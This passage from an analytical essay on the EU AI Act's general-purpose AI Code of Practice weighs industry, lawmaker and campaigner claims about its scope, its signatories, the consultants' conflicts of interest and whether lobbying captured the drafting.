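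The lawmakers called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to reinterpret and narrow an agreed law through a code of practice. Their legal argument was good, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk to include effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole. But the definition also requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, so not every risk to rights qualifies.

Both sides could call the text undemocratic because both believed that 13 appointed experts should not change a bargain struck by elected legislators. They disagreed about which parts the experts had changed. CCIA Europe pointed to an external testing requirement that the Act had left out, and the lawmakers pointed to risks that the Act had included. Both complaints could be correct, since they concern different measures.

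The two sides clashed directly over manipulation. Microsoft wanted to remove "harmful manipulation" from the list of risks that every signatory must assess, because it depends heavily on how companies deploy a model. The final Code kept it, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, and cyber offence. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes when searching for other systemic risks, but they may conclude that none qualifies, so this requirement only partly meets the lawmakers' objection.

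IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that lawmakers also raised a procedural complaint in July, asking why most providers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes.

### What companies were already doing

Another defence of the safety measures is that many companies had already adopted similar ones. Lily Stelling and colleagues tested this in *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (July 2025). For each safety and security measure in the third draft, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and reports on individual models, for relevant passages. They found passages from at least five companies for most measures.

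The study makes it harder to argue that the measures as a whole were unrealistic. But a relevant passage may describe a weaker version of a measure or a promise the company has not kept, and the researchers said their comparison did not indicate legal compliance.

Existing company practice also cannot establish what the law requires. A company may do more than the law requires because of its customers, its reputation or its own view of the risks, and it can stop when circumstances change. Existing practice matters where the Act refers to the "state of the art", as it does for evaluations, but the practice of five firms need not be the standard for every firm.

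### The guidelines and the training-data template

CCIA Europe argued that companies could not judge the Code without the Commission's guidelines and its template for summarising training data. It wanted the guidelines to clarify when fine-tuning a model makes a company a provider, and the template to protect trade secrets. The joint statement in May asked for an "innovation-friendly approach" to both documents.

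The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code and 15 days before the duties took effect, so CCIA Europe's complaint about timing was fair. The content of the guidelines partly accommodated industry's position, because their compute threshold for modified models leaves most companies that fine-tune outside the rules.

The chairs of the safety chapter also worried about scope. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models and urged the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier to contest. Measures that are proportionate for a few leading laboratories might not be proportionate for a much larger group.

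The template followed on 24 July. Google had warned that the template would expose confidential business data and had asked for ranges instead of precise counts. The published version lets providers give the size of their training data in broad ranges. It also requires them to list the top 10% of internet domains they scraped, by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies. This is a fair reading of the Act's "sufficiently detailed summary", since recital 107 says the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights.

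### Whether signatories are worse off

CCIA Europe said signatories remained "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". A signatory commits to every measure in the chapters it signs, while other providers need only satisfy the Act. If some measures go beyond the Act, the signatory does extra work, with no guarantee that the Commission will find it compliant.

The argument holds only for measures that add duties not found in the Act. Where the Code is a fair reading of the Act, a non-signatory still has to take equivalent measures and explain them to the European Commission. The Commission says that signing reduces administrative work and gives more legal certainty. Whether these benefits outweigh the cost of measures such as external evaluation will depend on the company and on how strictly the AI Office treats non-signatories.

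Most leading Western providers signed. The Commission lists 21 companies that accepted the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* said the final text came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but that the company remained worried about "departures from EU copyright law", slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

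Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", as Stieffatre reported in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. Its choice counts against the claim that the safety measures were unacceptable, since that chapter contains the external evaluation requirement CCIA Europe had singled out. Industry opinion on the final text was also divided. The Business Software Alliance, which had signed the joint statement in May, now saw "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act", according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

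These decisions suggest that most large providers preferred the Code to the alternative. The charge of overreach could still be true, because a company might accept some extra duties in return for simpler supervision or a better reputation.

The break-ins of 2026 may show the practical difference. Signatories of the safety chapter, such as Anthropic and Google, have committed to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days of learning of the model's role. Meta is bound only by the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and if the research exemption covers the tests, Meta may have had no duty under the Act to report.

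## The dispute over whether industry captured the process

Industry and the campaign groups each complained that the other had the advantage in drafting the Code. Much of the disagreement arose because industry counted how many providers took part, while the campaign groups looked at how much access providers had to the people writing the text.

### A small minority with better access

In October 2024 CCIA Europe said that providers made up 5% of the almost 1,000 participants the AI Office had admitted, or about 50. After the first draft of the code, *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a post on the association's policy blog, Disruptive Competition Project, put the share at 4%, or about 40. It said this imbalance disadvantaged developers.

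Google made a similar complaint to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025, saying that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, made the remark public in April 2025. Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* also described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". That was misleading, because the AI Office had appointed the chairs as independent experts, not as representatives of civil society organisations.

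The campaigners counted organisations instead of participants. By their count, the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, and 15 US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the provider workshops. The list therefore had a little over 30 companies, about 8% of the approved organisations. Providers were a small minority by either count, but neither percentage covers all of industry, because trade associations and downstream providers were in other categories.

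Participants did not vote on the text, where the providers' small share would have mattered most, but that share could still matter in the large online meetings. According to the campaigners, participants had to submit questions beforehand on an online platform where others could vote for them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Fifty providers among 1,000 participants could not expect to win many of those votes. The campaigners were therefore too quick to write that "only a superficial reading" could support Google's complaint.

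Providers had another route to the chairs, however. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice drafting* (2024) said the workshops would let providers talk directly with the chairs in each of the four drafting rounds, in addition to the meetings open to everyone. The chairs would ask guiding questions, for instance about what providers had written in the public consultation. In a workshop with about 30 others, a company can explain a problem, hear the chair's doubts and answer them, which is usually impossible in a meeting of several hundred where participants have to hope that others will vote for their questions.

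Providers were thus outnumbered in the meetings open to everyone but had much better access to the chairs.

### What other participants could do

The campaigners based their report on interviews with insiders and on lobby papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted confidentially to EU governments. The participants they name came from think tanks, civil society groups and a writers' association, and none was a chair or worked for a provider. The interviews are good evidence of how the process looked from outside the provider workshops, but weak evidence of what happened inside them.

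Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said the open meetings had no chat function and that participants could react to speakers only with emojis. Participants could not unmute themselves, and although they could apply for a speaking slot, the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document under discussion. The European Commission had described the November 2024 meetings as a chance to give verbal feedback and question the chairs. Both accounts can be true if only a few people got to speak.

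Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants but did not receive one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. Civil society groups often had only one or two people following the whole process. They had long asked for a workshop of their own but got one only after the third draft. According to van der Geest, officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible. The fourth round of provider workshops was scheduled for the same stage, in late March 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

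The AI Office had announced before the drafting began that providers would have extra access. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society.

The missing minutes are harder to defend. The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest to participate in the drawing-up* (2024) said that all participants would receive minutes of the provider workshops, and the Commission repeated the promise in October and December. According to the campaigners' sources, participants had still not received them by April 2025. If so, other groups could not respond to what providers had told the chairs, because they did not know what had been said. The Commission was more open with the later code on marking AI-generated content. Its *First working groups convened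 to advance Code of Practice* (2025) has the minutes and a list of participants attached for anyone to download.

### The Commission's denial

The Commission rejected the report's main charge. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet's article for Euronews, quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second statement is wrong if taken literally, since the Commission itself had announced the provider workshops as an additional channel. Regnier may have meant only that the open meetings and written comments were available to everyone. The Commission could have argued that providers deserved extra meetings, but that would have meant acknowledging that they had more access.

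Regnier spoke for the Commission, not for the companies. The campaigners have made similar charges about later legislation. For example, LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's proposals for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, with the lobbying positions of large technology companies. DigitalEurope published a rebuttal in February 2026 and CCIA declined to comment, but both were responding to the reports on later laws, not to the charges about the Code.

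### Who saw the late text

On 30 June 2025, ten days before the final Code came out, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) made the more serious charge that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them "exclusive access" to the latest draft. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society, a non-profit.

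Nemitz and Oueslati were both well placed to hear about such meetings, but their opinion piece gives no source for the claim. The lawmakers' July complaint partly supports it, since they asked why most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. But "most providers" is a wider group than a few US companies. It therefore seems likely that providers had early access, but the only evidence that US companies alone had it is Nemitz and Oueslati's claim.

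Late access matters more than an early workshop because others have no time to respond. A company that sees the nearly finished text can ask for a change to a single sentence, and nobody else will know about the request until after publication. The chairs may have had an innocent reason for giving late access, such as wanting the companies that would apply the Code to check it for errors, but that would not be a reason to keep the text from everyone else.

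### The consultants and the complaint to the Ombudsman

The campaigners also objected to the firms the Commission had hired to support the AI Office: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to model providers.

- In 2023 Wavestone announced that Microsoft had chosen it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It won a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, when it was already working on the Code.
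- Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, described itself as "a key partner" to companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, and can join task forces on EU policy and give input on research priorities.

How much these ties matter depends on what the consultants did. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants managed communications, prepared meetings and collected questions, which gave them little influence over the text. But the insiders said the consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments. This task is more sensitive because chairs with a few weeks to read hundreds of submissions may rely on the summaries. The campaigners gave no example of a slanted summary.

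It is also unclear whether the consultants stood to gain more from stricter or looser rules. Wavestone also advised companies on complying with the AI Act, a business that benefits from demanding rules. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. He considered them "not illegal" but possibly problematic for democracy, and wanted to know whether the firms had declared them.

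The two groups said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). In June 2025 they took the matter to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration by EU institutions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that they argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules, and that the Commission's tender conditions excluded firms whose conflicting interests might affect their work.

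They also cited a 2020 case, apparently the one reported in Agence Europe's *Commission should have been "more vigilant" in the 'BlackRock' case*. The Commission had hired the asset manager BlackRock to study how banking supervision should account for environmental and social factors, and the Ombudsman criticised how the Commission had checked for conflicts of interest. The precedent is helpful but not exact, because BlackRock was to write the study itself, whereas independent chairs wrote the Code.

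The outcome of the complaint is unclear. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three ongoing inquiries into AI, and none concerns the consultants. One involves the Code, but it follows a complaint from a member of the European Parliament about energy reporting. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes another, into how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability when it adopts harmonised standards for AI. A civil society organisation had complained about unbalanced representation and unpublished minutes, much as the campaigners had over the Code.

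CCIA Europe's lawyers had also warned against outsourcing the AI Office's work to consultants, though they were worried about accountability rather than the consultants' ties to CCIA Europe's members. Both sides would still have had reason to welcome a full account of what the consultants did.

### The change on discrimination

The campaigners' best evidence that lobbying affected the text concerns discrimination. The second draft divided risks into those every signatory had to assess and additional ones to consider. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* confirms that the mandatory list included large-scale illegal discrimination, along with cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to become optional. The chairs moved it to the optional list in the third draft.

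Identical wording strongly suggests that the companies coordinated or copied from a common source, perhaps a trade association's draft. Neither is improper in itself. Civil society groups also coordinated, sending the Commission a joint letter opposing the new list, which the digital rights organisation Center for Democracy & Technology published (CDT, 2025). Everyone could read and reply to that letter, whereas the campaigners had to obtain the companies' papers from confidential sources.

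The sequence of events fits the campaigners' explanation, but the chairs could also have misread the Act without any lobbying. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) suggests that they had adopted a narrow reading, in which a systemic risk must be caused by the high-impact capabilities that set the most advanced models apart. Discrimination would often fail this test, because much simpler models can discriminate too. CDT treated the change as a legal mistake, pointing out that the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of systemic risk.

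The rest of the third draft gives this explanation some support. The chairs also put risks to democracy and other fundamental rights on the optional list, which prompted the lawmakers' letter that ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported. A narrow reading of "systemic" would explain all of these changes, while a concession to Google and Microsoft would explain only the change on discrimination. The two explanations are compatible, since the companies may have persuaded the chairs to adopt the narrow reading.

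Other participants had asked for the opposite. In its comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) had urged the chairs to broaden the description of the discrimination risk by dropping the words "large-scale" and "illegal". It argued that "large-scale" could lower the priority of discrimination against small minorities, and that nobody yet knew how anti-discrimination law applied to these models. The chairs ended up much closer to the companies' position on this point.

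### From access to capture

To establish capture, the campaigners would need to show that the companies' access changed the text and that the change served the companies at the public's expense. Influence alone does not meet this standard, since a company may get a test removed from the Code by pointing out that it is unworkable.

One way to tell persuasion from undue influence is to ask whether the chairs would have made the same change if someone else had put forward the same argument. A university researcher could make the same sound point about the definition of systemic risk as a provider, but a threat not to sign works only when it comes from a provider. Drafting continued after Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, walked out. One civil society participant told the campaigners that the Code would have been "a joke" if the large providers had refused to sign, and thought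 the chairs would give companies just enough to get their signatures.

This test is imperfect because the people writing a voluntary code have good reason to care whether companies will use it. Chairs can also be misled without any threat. If they hear in private that a measure is impossible, and nobody who knows better is in the room, they may weaken it in good faith. A fair process must therefore also let opponents see and answer an argument before the chairs decide. By the campaigners' account, the provider workshops did not allow this, whether or not they changed the code's text.

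The companies' defeats count against the strongest version of the charge. The final Code kept external evaluation and kept harmful manipulation as a mandatory risk, despite their objections. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reported that CCIA Europe continued to criticise the final text, but this is weaker evidence. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that companies often call new rules unworkable and then comply with them, so a lobby group might complain even about a text that gave it most of what it wanted.

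A few wins or losses cannot show whether industry captured the process, because either side can choose examples that suit it. A better test would be to list every request each group made, judge how well the group argued for it, and check whether the chairs accepted it. If providers succeeded much more often than other groups with arguments of similar quality, that would be good evidence of undue influence.

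Even then, the influence might not have come through the workshops. In February 2025, a month before the third draft, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised the Code a week earlier, but the Commission had also made competitiveness a priority of its own. The chairs may have been responding to a political preference for lighter rules, which companies could have helped to create by lobbying politicians rather than by talking to the chairs.

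Some of the evidence needed to decide between these explanations exists. In December 2025 Mateus Carvalho, a researcher in Florence, asked the Commission for documents about the drafting and published the correspondence on AsktheEU, a website for such requests. In February 2026 the Commission listed the kinds of documents it held and asked him to limit his request to 15. He replied that 15 was too few for meaningful research and asked for more than 1,000, though he was willing to accept fewer. The Commission then sent him three replies with attachments.

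| Record | What it could show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Written comments on the second draft (229 general forms, 150 on risk assessment) | Who wanted the discrimination change, and why | Held by the Commission |
| Minutes of workshops (five documents) | Which arguments the chairs heard | Held by the Commission |
| Consultants' contract and reports (about eight documents) | What the consultants did | Held by the Commission |
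| Consultants' declarations of interest | Whether the Commission knew about their ties to providers | Not in Carvalho's request |
| A log of who received the late drafts, and when | Whether US companies alone saw the text | Not in Carvalho's request |

The minutes may be less revealing than they sound. The Commission promised only "high-level" minutes, and the provider workshops took place under the Chatham House rule, which forbids attributing a remark to the person who made it. A reader might learn that someone objected to the discrimination risk without learning that it was Google.

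The 150 comments on risk assessment are more promising, because they date from the stage just before the chairs moved discrimination to the optional list. If independent researchers made the same legal argument as Google and Microsoft, the chairs had a reason to accept it apart from the companies' power. If only providers and their associations made it, and most other participants gave good reasons against it, the campaigners' explanation would become much more likely.
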